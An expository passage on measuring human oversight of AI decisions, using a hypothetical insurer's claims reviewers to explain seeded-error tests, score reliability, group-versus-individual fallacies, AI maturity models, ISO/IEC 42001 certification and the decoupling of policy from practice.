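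Policies can also lose their effect. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of a risk assessment tool and then drifted back towards their earlier behaviour. An experiment that ended after a few weeks would not have detected the drift. The bonuses, labels and instructions in the experiments above might wear off in the same way, or employees might get better at gaming them.

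### Why an average does not describe Joost

If the insurer tries a new bonus and the average catch rate rises by 5 points, every reviewer may have improved by 5 points. Or half may have improved by 20 while the other half got worse by 10, perhaps because they took the bonus as a sign that management cared only about numbers. The average would poorly predict the change for any reviewer in the second case.

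Differences on this scale are plausible. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, the average effect was close to zero, but managers from firms with AI agents on their charts lost 7 points, while the others gained 1.5, a gain that could easily be chance. In Skitka's second experiment, the crews that learned about typical errors followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, with a standard deviation of 1.72. If their scores were normally distributed, nearly a quarter of these crews did worse than the average crew without that training.

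Personal attitudes can matter more than a policy. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week or more before the task. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics, while the bonus and the early errors had no clear effect. This favours assessing individuals, but the study did not assign attitudes at random, so a manager who persuaded employees to be more sceptical might not get the same result.

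To learn how a policy affects Joost himself, the insurer would have to observe him under both versions, for example by alternating the quota from week to week. That takes a lot of data. If his true catch rate were 36% under one quota and 54% under the other, the insurer would need about 115 seeded errors under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Joost might also learn to spot the seeded errors, or carry habits from one week into the next. For most policies, an employer will have to settle for the average effect across reviewers and some idea of how much the effect varies between them.

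### Why comparing firms can mislead

It would be much easier to compare firms that already have different policies. Say that one insurer has a loose quota and its reviewers catch 54% of seeded errors, while its competitor has a tight quota and a catch rate of 36%. The gap has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the quota + gap that would exist under the same quota

The first insurer may have attracted more careful reviewers through the self-selection that Felin and Foss describe. If those reviewers would catch 48% even under the tight quota, the quota accounts for only 6 of the 18 points. The bias can also make a strict policy look less effective than it is. A firm may introduce strict checks because its reviewers have been missing errors, so the policy coincides with poor results that it did not cause.

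In Wiles and colleagues' data, among managers who read that an AI tool had written the documents, those from firms with AI agents on their organisation charts scored 44% and the rest scored 49%. The label was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the gap. The firms with AI agents on their charts were more often large and in technology or finance, and their managers tended to be less senior and to use AI more. Years in such a firm may have made these managers less careful, or the firms may employ different kinds of people. A survey linking each firm's chart to its managers' accuracy could not distinguish these explanations.

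An insurer with several offices could do better by introducing the new quota in a few offices at a time, in random order, and planting the same kinds of errors in every office throughout. The offices still waiting would show what would have happened without the change, and a long enough trial would show whether the effect fades. Randomising whole offices also keeps reviewers working under different rules from sitting side by side and picking up each other's habits, but it gives the analyst only as many independent comparisons as there are offices. With four or five offices, the insurer would face the same problem as the researchers who had thousands of exam results but only 44 classrooms.

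## What individual scores say about an organisation, and what an organisation's score says about individuals

A regulator that wants to rate the claims office may have only the test scores of its 40 reviewers. A competitor thinking of hiring Joost may know only that his office has a good reputation. Both want to judge one unit of analysis from evidence about another.

People can commit the ecological fallacy by drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups, or the atomistic fallacy by drawing conclusions about groups from figures for individuals.

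### Robinson's census figures

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) is the classic demonstration of the ecological fallacy. It used data from the 1930 US census, in which 9.9% of immigrants aged 10 or over were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people that age born in the country. Among individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was small but positive, at 0.118. Across the country's nine census divisions, however, the correlation was −0.619, meaning that divisions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Someone who had only the figures for divisions might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than everyone else. A likely explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in divisions where most other people could read.

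A correlation across groups can also have the same direction as the correlation across individuals but a very different size. In a country that gave Black children much worse schooling, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine divisions.

A regional percentage depends only on totals, such as how many immigrants and how many illiterate people live in a region. Many different numbers of illiterate immigrants would fit the same totals. Robinson expressed the relation between the correlations as

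r_e = k₁r − k₂r_w

Here r_e is the correlation across groups, r is the correlation across all individuals, and r_w is the average correlation within groups. The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how strongly the two characteristics cluster by group. The correlations r_e and r can be equal only if r_w is at least as strong as r, which Robinson thought almost never happened in real data.

The insurer's offices could produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose the insurer has three offices of equal size and sends most of its recruits to the one with the best working conditions.

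| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewers who are new | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Catch rate of experienced reviewers | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Catch rate of new reviewers | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| Catch rate of the office | 68% | 71% | 74% |

In every office, new reviewers catch errors at a rate 10 points lower than their experienced colleagues, yet the office with the most new reviewers has the best score. A manager who saw only the first and last rows might replace experienced staff with recruits, which would make all three offices worse at catching errors.

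*A multilevel approach to theory and research in organizations* (Kozlowski and Klein, 2000) illustrates the atomistic fallacy with an example from recruitment. Even if research showed that people with higher cognitive ability do their own jobs better, it would not directly follow that a firm that hires such people will perform better, although it might.

Suppose that in the claims office, reviewers who refer three doubtful refusals a day to the senior reviewer let fewer errors through than those who refer one. The insurer then tells all 40 reviewers to refer three. The senior reviewer has time for 60 referrals a day and now receives 120, so half go unread. The finding about individuals was correct, but only while most reviewers referred few claims. Individual scores can also mislead because they don't show whether people make the same mistakes. The two readers who each catch 70% of errors,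 for example, may miss the same ones.

### What a group score is made of

Kozlowski and Klein distinguish several kinds of group property that need to be measured in different ways. Global properties, such as the number of reviewers or a screen that opens with "approve" already selected, originate at the level of the group, and an assessor can look them up.

A shared property begins with individuals, who become more alike in it as they work together. For example, most reviewers in an office may come to believe that their manager wants them to question the AI. Kozlowski and Klein attribute this convergence to processes including recruitment, departures, leadership and the socialisation of newcomers. If the reviewers agree, their average answer is a reasonable description of the office.

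A configural property comes from members' different contributions, which do not converge. The workflow's catch rate is configural because it depends on how much the senior reviewer catches of what the others miss.

In *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain*, Chan (1998) describes five "composition models", or ways of building a group measure from individual data. He illustrates them with surveys of workplace climate, but they apply equally to oversight.

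| Model | What the group score represents | Example from the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A sum or average, however much people differ | Average catch rate of the 40 reviewers |
| Direct consensus | Something that members have in common | Average answer to "I feel free to override the AI", if reviewers largely agree |
| Referent-shift consensus | A common view of the group | Average answer to "People here feel free to override the AI", if reviewers largely agree |
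| Dispersion | How much members differ | The spread of reviewers' override rates |
| Process | A group process that parallels an individual one | The office detects its own mistakes and changes its checks, as a careful reviewer would |

The wording of a question determines which model applies. Marta may feel free to override the AI but believe that her colleagues don't dare to. Chan similarly points out that averaging people's confidence in themselves does not measure their confidence in their team.

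The two consensus models need evidence that people agree. A common index is r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

The observed variance of the answers is s², and σ² is the variance they would have if people answered at random. On a five-point scale where every answer is equally likely, σ² is 2. If the reviewers' answers have a variance of 0.4, r_wg is 0.8, and most researchers would accept the average. If half the reviewers answer 2 and half answer 4, the variance is 1, r_wg is 0.5, and the average is 3, which none of them chose.

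Chan distinguishes two-peaked answers like these from a general lack of agreement. A single broad peak suggests that people have no common view, while two separate peaks suggest subgroups that agree among themselves, such as a day shift and an evening shift with different team leaders. In that case, the insurer would do better to score each shift separately. Checking for two peaks would also help with skill scores, since an office with both practised and lapsed reviewers could have the same average as one where everyone is mediocre.

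Agreement inside an office does not show that offices differ from one another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much they do, as a share of all the variation:

ICC = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The ICC is 0 when groups do not differ and 1 when everyone within a group has the same score. The ICC can help an assessor choose the unit of analysis. In Chan's example, if departments within an organisation all have the same average but organisations differ, the data support measuring the climate of the organisation rather than of the department.

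### What 20 seeded errors reveal

An ICC can also treat each person as a "group" of many decisions. A reviewer's true catch rate is the share of seeded errors they would catch if they faced an unlimited number under the same conditions. Suppose the 40 reviewers' true catch rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each reviewer faces 20 seeded errors.

A reviewer either catches or misses each seeded error. If the reviewer's true catch rate is p, the variance of that result is p(1 − p). The reviewers' true rates have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the average of this variance across them is 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.20. With 20 seeded errors, the sampling variance of a reviewer's score averages 0.20/20 = 0.01, which gives a standard error of 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

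Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. Here it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, so luck contributes as much to the ranking as ability does. If a reviewer catches 18 of the 20 errors, the best estimate of that reviewer's true rate is about 80%, halfway between the score of 90% and the office average of 70%. If the insurer sent the 10 lowest scorers for retraining, only about six would be among the 10 least able reviewers, assuming normally distributed abilities.

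The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a score from n decisions:

R = nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The ICC of a single decision, ρ, is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* uses the same formula to work out how many patients each hospital needs before its score is reliable enough. For the claims office it gives these requirements:

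| Reliability of one reviewer's score | Seeded errors each | Seeded errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 800 |
| 0.7 | 47 | 1,880 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 7,200 |

If the insurer plants an error in one claim out of 20, a reviewer has to check 1,600 claims to encounter 80 planted errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the score will be used. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* counts a reliability above 0.7 as high and 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable. A score with a reliability of 0.5 seems good enough to decide whom to offer extra practice, but not to decide whom to dismiss.

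The office average is much more precise. Its standard error is √(0.02/40), or about 2.2 points, if the 40 are a sample of the people the insurer might employ. As an estimate for these 40 alone, its standard error is 1.6 points, because chance in the test results is the only source of error. But we could infer little about Joost even from an exact office average. The reviewers' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, so nearly all of them are between 50% and 90%.

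Even when office averages are precise, the insurer may not be able to rank its offices reliably. If it staffs many offices of 40 at random from the same pool of reviewers, their true averages will have a standard deviation of 10/√40, or 1.6 points, the same as the test's error in an office average. The reliability of the office scores is therefore 0.5, the same as for individuals, because averaging reduces the real differences as much as the noise. Ranking offices is more reliable than ranking reviewers only if the offices differ by more than random staffing would produce, for instance because some have better software or more time per claim.

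### When the average reviewer is not the average claim

A precise average of the reviewers can still be the wrong number for the office. Suppose that in a second office, half the staff catch 90% of errors but handle only 20% of the cases, while the other half catch 50% and handle 80%. The average person catches 70%. If the AI is equally likely to be wrong on any case, the office catches

(0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.58

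The difference of 12 points comes from the relation between workload and skill. If L is a reviewer's workload divided by the average workload, then

office catch rate = average reviewer's catch rate + covariance of L and catch rate

The careful half have L = 0.4 and the others L = 1.6. Each half differs from the average workload by 0.6 and from the average catch rate by 0.20, in opposite directions, so the covariance is −0.6 × 0.20 = −0.12. If everyone handled the same number of claims, the covariance would be zero and the two figures would match.

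A bonus for closed claims could plausibly produce this pattern, since reviewers who open every file close fewer claims. A test that gives every reviewer 20 seeded errors would miss it, because it weights all reviewers equally. If the errors were instead spread evenly through the ordinary flow of claims, the busy reviewers would get most of them, and the measured catch rate would be near 58%.

Sharing the work out evenly might not get the insurer to 70%. The careful reviewers may catch 90% partly because they have so few claims, and an even split would give them two and a half times as many.

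### Doctors and their practices

Medicine and education have scored both individuals and institutions for decades. *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care* (Roberts, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) analysed questionnaires from 7,721 patients about 105 family doctors in 25 English practices. Differences between doctors accounted for 6.4% of the variance in ratings of doctors' communication, and differences between practices for 1.8%. Nearly all the rest came from differences between patients' ratings of the same doctor.

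These figures suggest that roughly 22% of the variation between doctors, or 1.8/(1.8 + 6.4), lies between practices. Knowing a practice's true score would therefore reduce the typical error in a guess about one of its doctors by only about 12%. If a doctor's true score is 10 points above average, the best estimate is that the practice as a whole is about 2 points above average.

The split depended heavily on what patients were rating. Practices accounted for 10.6% of the variance in ratings of the building's cleanliness, and doctors for 0.3%. For the helpfulness of receptionists, the figures were 7.3% and 0.5%. Catching an error in a claim file is probably more like communication than cleanliness, because it depends so much on who reads the file, but a second check or a software default may affect everyone in an office. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable split for AI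 oversight.

Roberts and colleagues also found that high-scoring practices usually contained only high-scoring doctors, whereas low-scoring practices had doctors who ranged from poor to very good. The average rating was 87.5 out of 100, and part of the reason may be that a high average leaves little room for low individual scores. In a claims office of 40 reviewers with equal workloads and an average catch rate of 95%, at most four can have a catch rate of 50%, even if all the others are perfect. With an average of 70%, up to 24 could.

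The study suggests using practice scores to screen for problems, then surveying individual doctors where the score is low. For a regulator of AI oversight, this would mean testing offices first, then individual reviewers only in the weak ones. There is less evidence that high scores are reassuring, because the study deliberately recruited 15 practices from the lowest quarter of a national survey and only five, with 24 participating doctors, from the highest.

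Such percentages are easy to misread. *Variation in Quality of Diabetes Care* (O'Connor, Rush and colleagues, 2007) examined the blood sugar control of 2,589 patients of 120 physicians at 18 clinics. Patients accounted for 95.4% of the variance, physicians for 2.8% and clinics for 1.9%. The figure for physicians may understate their influence. Adding a further type of drug was among the strongest predictors of improvement, and O'Connor and colleagues point out that their model credits this to the patient, although physicians usually propose it.

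All 18 clinics also belonged to one medical group and used the same list of approved drugs. An ICC reflects only differences between units, so a policy they all share contributes nothing to it. If every office of the insurer gives reviewers 90 seconds per claim, the quota will account for none of the variance between offices, even if relaxing it would greatly improve all of them. A small share of variance between organisations is therefore poor evidence that organisational policy has little effect.

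### Reliability when money or jobs depend on it

American health plans have scored physicians on the cost of their care and used the scores to steer patients towards cheaper physicians. Adams, Mehrotra and Thomas (2010) found that the median reliability of these scores ranged from 0.05 for vascular surgeons to 0.79 for gastroenterologists and ear, nose and throat specialists. Overall, 59% of physicians had scores with a reliability below 0.70. The researchers estimated that a scheme labelling the cheapest quarter of physicians "lower cost" would mislabel 22% of all physicians.

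Some experts proposed scoring physician groups instead of individual physicians. Mehrotra, Adams and Thomas (2010) tested this with data from Massachusetts and found that the group scores were more reliable but did not predict well how individual physicians in the group performed, so a patient who chose a "low-cost" group could still end up with an expensive doctor.

Scores for individual teachers are also prone to error. *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models* (Schochet and Chiang, 2010) simulated schemes that judge teachers by how much their pupils' test scores rise. With one year of data, the schemes would wrongly flag an average teacher, or miss one who really differed from the average, about 35% of the time. Three years of data reduced this to about 25%. Scores for whole schools had less error.

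More years of data help only as far as the person's performance stays the same. *Analysis of the stability of teacher-level growth scores* (Lash, Makkonen and colleagues, 2016) found that in one Nevada school district, half or more of the variance in teachers' scores came from random or otherwise unstable sources and so could not predict future performance. The insurer would face this problem if it collected 80 seeded errors per reviewer over two years. A reviewer's performance could decline during that time, and the pooled score would then average the periods before and after the decline without accurately measuring either.

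### Who benefits from AI help

A large study of radiologists suggests that it is difficult for an employer to use individual scores to decide who should work with AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. The radiologists estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the probability that each of 15 findings was present, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value, and counted a smaller error with AI as a benefit.

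The average effect was small, but individual effects ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3. Some of that spread was luck, so Yu and colleagues moved each person's result towards the average, as with the reviewer whose 90% became 80%. After this correction, the half of the radiologists who benefited most from the AI gained 0.47 points and the other half lost 0.36. The tiny p-value for that difference means little, because dividing people by their own results always produces a gap. The spread remaining after the correction is better evidence that the AI helped some people and hurt others.

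Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance, whether considered separately or together. Skill without AI did not predict the benefit either, but radiologists who were better alone were generally still better with assistance. Testing radiologists without AI could therefore help a hospital judge who will read well with it, but not who will improve by using it.

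When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit much more. This relationship largely disappeared when they used separate cases for the two measurements. It was largely due to regression to the mean, because someone who is unlucky on a set of cases has a high error without AI and so appears to improve with it.

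The claims office could make the same mistake with training. With a reliability of 0.5, reviewers who score 50% on a first set of 20 seeded errors will average about 60% on a second set, even if they have not improved. If the insurer trained only those reviewers, their average would rise by about 10 points even if the course had no effect. To avoid this, the insurer could use one set of errors to choose reviewers for training and another to measure their starting point, or leave some of the low scorers untrained for comparison.

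The AI's accuracy mattered more than any characteristic of the radiologists. Their error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference value, and rose by 16.8 when it was more than 80 points off. But the AI was that far off in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 where it was within 20 points, so an average over all readings mostly describes how people respond to an AI that is nearly right. This may help explain why experience made no difference here, while in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues it helped radiologists when the AI was wrong.

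The AI model in the experiment is now old, and current systems may have different effects. Later research has not settled who benefits. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pools many studies, found that seniority and the type of scan together explained 52% of the variation between studies in how well physicians performed with AI. Junior physicians did worse, but the difference was significant only after the analysis adjusted for the type of scan. This result compares studies, so applying it to one junior doctor would risk Robinson's error. It also concerns how well physicians performed with AI, not how much AI improved their performance. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of research on three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement from AI assistance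 for either junior or senior radiologists.

Yu and colleagues conclude that, without reliable predictors, hospitals may need to measure each radiologist's response to the AI on realistic cases. Judging by the numbers above, this would probably take many cases, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score.

### Case mix and assignment

Beck and colleagues found that some errors are much harder to catch than others. If managers give the hardest claims to their best reviewers, those reviewers may get the lowest scores.

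| | Experienced reviewer | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on simple claims | 90% | 80% |
| Catch rate on complicated claims | 60% | 40% |
| Share of claims that are complicated | 80% | 10% |
| Overall catch rate | 66% | 76% |

The experienced reviewer is better at both kinds of claim but scores 10 points lower overall because a larger share of their claims are the harder kind. In a test, giving both reviewers the same seeded errors would make their overall scores comparable. With real errors, the insurer would have to assign claims at random for a while or compare the reviewers separately on each kind of claim.

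A score can be highly reliable and still reflect differences between patients rather than quality of care. *The profile inter‐unit reliability* (He, Dahlerus and colleagues, 2019), a study of how dialysis centres are scored, warns that a high reliability value can be a sign that the score needs further adjustment for those differences. Without that adjustment, a centre that always treats sicker patients will get a consistently bad score, which will be rated as very reliable. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* also notes that poor adjustment can inflate reliability, and reports that different ways of calculating reliability give different answers for the same data.

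He and colleagues add that a measure with a reliability near zero can still identify extreme cases. Suppose an insurer has 400 reviewers, of whom 399 catch 70% of errors and one catches 20%. A test with 20 seeded errors has a reliability of only about 0.06, because almost all the reviewers are equally good. The weak reviewer will typically catch about four of the 20, and any given colleague would score that low less than once in 100,000 tests. The test may therefore find a reviewer who has stopped checking, even though it cannot rank the staff.

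An insurer also has to decide who is responsible for an error. If a reviewer approves a wrong refusal and the senior reviewer passes it too, the miss could count against either or both. Rules for assigning responsibility affect results a great deal in medicine, where several physicians often treat the same patient. Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues (2010) report in *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?* that replacing the most common rule with another would move between 17% and 61% of physicians into a different cost category.

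### Turnover

If the insurer replaces one reviewer a month, 12 of the 40 will have left after a year. The office's average score can then change even if the 28 who stayed perform as before. If the 12 who left were typical and their replacements start at 50%, the average falls from 70% to 64%. If those who left averaged 60% and their replacements average 70%, it rises to 73%. A manager could easily take credit for that rise by pointing to a new training course.

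The insurer can separate these effects by reporting the average for reviewers who took both tests alongside the average for everyone employed at the time. The first shows whether the reviewers who stayed changed, and the second shows how well the current staff catch errors. The most reliable individual scores will come from reviewers who stay long enough to meet 80 seeded errors. In a high-turnover office these reviewers are the least typical, and they may differ from those who leave after three months.

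## What AI maturity models and checklists measure, and whether such scores predict conduct

Testing 40 reviewers individually can require thousands of seeded errors. A regulator could read the insurer's policies and interview its managers in a few days, so rating the whole organisation is an attractive alternative. Whether such a rating can replace individual testing depends partly on the evidence it is based on.

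### What a ticked box shows

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. The institutions can use it to measure the maturity of their own human oversight. The EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance.

The checklist contains 41 separate statements, which differ in what an institution needs before it can tick them.

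| What a tick requires | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A document, record or written procedure | 11 | A governance framework; a list of the skills each role needs; a task description that mentions overriding the system |
| A working condition | 18 | Training on automation bias; a maximum workload per shift; an override button that is easy to reach |
| Measurement or examination of behaviour | 12 | Reaction times; analysis of overrides; tests without the automated system |

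A few statements could go in a different group. For instance, the table's working conditions include a "formal mechanism" that lets operators halt the whole system, but that mechanism might exist only on paper.

Only three of the 12 behavioural statements clearly compare people's decisions with a known right answer. These cover periodic tests without the automated system, regular planted anomalies, and a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond to those anomalies. The others can be ambiguous. For example, a rise in overrides may mean that reviewers have become more careful or the AI has become worse. The EDPS treats a need for frequent intervention as a sign of poor system design.

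The checklist also has no pass mark. An insurer that plants errors every month and finds that its reviewers catch 20% of them can tick the same boxes as one whose reviewers catch 90%. The EDPS doesn't provide levels or a scoring rule either, so an organisation that wants a maturity score has to invent its own.

### What the maturity models rate

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) provides levels for rating "supervision", its term for control and oversight together. In this usage, control prevents failures before or while a system runs, and oversight mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid them.

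At level 1, a team has not defined its risks and publishes nothing about its controls. At level 2, it publishes some measures but understands the risks only partly, and often wrongly claims that oversight addresses them. At level 3, it publicly and correctly matches its risks to its supervision methods, but does not monitor every important risk. At level 4, it also analyses trade-offs, but only in some phases of development or without continuous monitoring. At level 5, it covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed for similar systems, and publishes its measures before it uses the system, even internally.

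An insurer that tests its reviewers every month but keeps its methods confidential could not reach level 3 on this scale. Manheim and Homewood argue that outsiders cannot distinguish real risk reduction from "safety-washing" unless the documentation is public or an outside party has reviewed it. That is a good reason to demand openness, but it means that a firm's level reflects both how well it supervises its AI and how much it discloses. Manheim and Homewood also propose a numerical measure of supervision, but it is not used to set the levels.

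Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, based a more detailed model on a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It has 60 statements about what a firm does, such as whether it regularly evaluates and documents bias in its AI systems. For each statement, an evaluator rates three things as low, medium or high: how much of the topic the firm covers, how robust the work is (for example, whether trained people do it regularly with enough resources), and how wide a range of people the firm consults. The evaluator combines these ratings into a score from 1 to 5, and has to cite evidence for it and distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that the firm does not do the work.

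Dotan and colleagues concede that the model does not score whether a firm's efforts to reduce risk succeed, so a firm could appear mature while performing badly. They made this choice partly because NIST did, and partly because ideas such as fairness depend so much on context that firms should define them for themselves. The second reason is less persuasive for oversight, because an insurer and its regulator can agree in advance, for example, that a refusal is wrong if it overlooks the customer's add-on.

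The "health check" in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* rates organisations on eight scales, with separate scales for oversight posture and for how well an organisation sustains its employees' skills. The oversight scale starts with no systematic human review. At level 2 people step in after problems appear, at level 3 they review outputs before anyone acts on them, and at level 4 they monitor the AI and intervene only in exceptional cases. At level 5 they set goals and limits, and the AI works with little supervision.

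A firm at level 5 therefore checks fewer individual outputs than one at level 3. The researchers say that higher levels are not inherently better and decline to add the scales together. They hypothesise that what matters is whether an organisation's checks and safeguards are sufficient for the authority it gives its AI.

Their evidence comes from interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Oversight was usually at Level 3, but most interviewees put their organisations at one of the two lowest levels for sustaining skills. None chose the top two levels, which the researchers extrapolated from what interviewees thought organisations should do. A firm can therefore have people review every output while those people become less able to do it. Separate scales for oversight and skills make this visible, although an interview with a manager cannot show how many errors reviewers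 miss.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A certificate seems more reassuring than a self-assessment because an outside auditor has to approve it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the policies, roles, risk assessments, controls and reviews through which an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses.

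The organisation first chooses what the management system will cover, such as the whole firm or a single service. It then assesses its risks, compares its controls with the 38 listed in the standard's annex, and justifies any it leaves out. It also has to decide what competence its people need, monitor how well the system works, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. A certification body checks all this against the standard, usually with a visit every year and a full reassessment every three years.

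The certificate applies to the management system. It does not guarantee that an AI product is accurate or that reviewers catch its mistakes, and neither the standard nor the AI Act sets a minimum catch rate. If the insurer measured its catch rate, found that it was 40%, and drew up a plan to improve it, an auditor could reasonably treat this as evidence that the management system was working. Meanwhile, customers might still have their claims wrongly refused because reviewers missed the AI's mistakes.

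The scope also limits what outsiders can infer. If the certificate covers only the insurer's customer chatbot, it says nothing about the claims office.

### How levels turn into scores

Maturity levels put organisations in order but don't show how far apart they are. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* is a 2024 survey of 1,000 large firms by researchers at Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture. It gives the five levels of each organisational component 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points and averages the scores, which assumes that every step between levels is worth the same.

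Suppose our insurer is at level 3 for both training and monitoring, while a competitor is at level 2 for training and level 5 for monitoring. With equal steps between levels, the competitor leads by 62.5 to 50. But if moving from level 2 to level 3 brings the most benefit, the five levels might be worth 0, 20, 70, 90 and 100 points, and our insurer would lead by 70 to 60. We cannot tell from the level descriptions which set of points is right.

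Dotan and colleagues' scoring rule has a similar problem. It counts a low judgement as one point, a medium as two and a high as three, then converts the total to a score. A total of 3 scores 1, 4 or 5 scores 2, 6 or 7 scores 3, 8 scores 4, and 9 scores 5. A firm with three mediums and a firm with two highs and a low therefore both score 3. If the low is for robustness, the second firm may have a thorough check that staff carry out only when they remember.

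An average score can also be high when something essential is missing. The Stanford and Accenture survey averages scores for eight organisational components. A firm that scored 0 for monitoring and control and 100 for each of the other seven would average 87.5, the minimum for the top level.

Oversight often depends on every step working, so an average score across the steps can hide a failure. Suppose reviewers open every file and recognise 90% of the errors but have no power to correct them. The average of 100%, 90% and 0% is 63%, but the office stops 1 × 0.9 × 0 = 0% of the errors.

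*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses gates, minimum requirements that a good average cannot replace. It awards a released version of an AI agent between 0 and 7 stripes and separately grades the evidence, from documentation to independent testing. An agent cannot earn more than two stripes until someone has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs. A regulator could likewise refuse to rate a claims office above level 2 until the office had results from tests with seeded errors.

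Their trial also showed that ratings can depend heavily on which evidence the assessor sees. They had language models rate 30 public agents from code and documentation. When the models rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. An insurer may similarly influence its own rating by choosing which files to show an assessor. Human evaluators can disagree even about identical files, and Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" in how people apply their guidelines.

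### Executives rating their own firms

Self-report adds further problems. In the Stanford and Accenture survey, senior executives answered for their own firms and were asked about safeguards only for the risks they had named as relevant. An executive who names one risk and has dealt with it fully can therefore get a perfect operational score, while one who names six and has dealt with four gets a lower score. Firms that named more risks had lower operational scores. They may have had harder problems to solve, but the same pattern would appear if some executives named only the risks they had under control.

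In the survey, 9% of firms reached the top level for organisational maturity, which concerns plans, processes and leadership, but only 0.8% reached it for operational maturity, which concerns safeguards in actual systems. The researchers interpreted this as a gap between planning and execution. There probably is one, but the scoring exaggerates it, because a half-developed organisational process earns some points, whereas a safeguard earns 100 if it is fully operational and otherwise nothing.

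Finally, most maturity models assume that organisations develop in the same order. Dotan and colleagues point out that some models place policies before practice, or support from senior management last. In small firms the founder is often the first supporter, and staff may check AI output for years before anyone writes a policy. One start-up worried that it would score lower on a maturity model for this. The researchers behind the health check had published a five-level maturity model of their own, but concluded from their interviews that it hid more than it showed.

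### Decoupling

If a good rating depends on documents, firms have a reason to produce them, but this need not change anyone's work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to, even if the structures do not make the work more efficient. The structures bring legitimacy, which helps an organisation attract support and survive. When they conflict with daily work, an organisation can keep both by separating them and not inspecting the work too closely. The lasting gap between formal policies and daily practice is called decoupling.

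The insurer might require reviewers to open the file before they approve a refusal, but also set a quota that leaves 90 seconds per claim. As long as nobody compares the rule with the quota, the insurer can show the regulator its rule and show investors its productivity. This doesn't require anyone to lie, since the manager who wrote the rule may believe that reviewers follow it.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) describes a second kind of decoupling, in which people follow a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. For example, reviewers might open every file, as the log confirms, but never see the add-ons, which are in a separate system. An assessor who compared the log with the rule would find nothing wrong. Planting a missed add-on in the queue would reveal either kind of decoupling, because it tests whether the policy achieves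 its purpose.

One of the health-check interviews suggests that formal rules and looser habits can coexist. A bank required human involvement in all its AI systems, and the researchers gave this policy as their clearest example of the second-highest level of governance. Yet the bank's interviewee said that employees were copying AI-generated content into their work without leaving any trace of its source. The bank's rule may work well for approved systems, but it cannot ensure that anyone checks unrecorded AI use.

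### What workers and managers report

Several recent surveys suggest that such gaps are common. The survey for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The researchers worked with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of workers say they have used AI output without evaluating it, 56% say they have made mistakes at work because of AI, and only two in five say their employer has a policy or guidance on generative AI.

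These totals cannot show whether policies help because, like Robinson's census figures, they are consistent with opposite conclusions about individuals. If both figures describe the same workers, between 6% and 40% of them had a policy and still used output unchecked. At the low end, 15% of workers with a policy used output unchecked, compared with all of those without one. At the high end, everyone with a policy did so, compared with 43% of those without.

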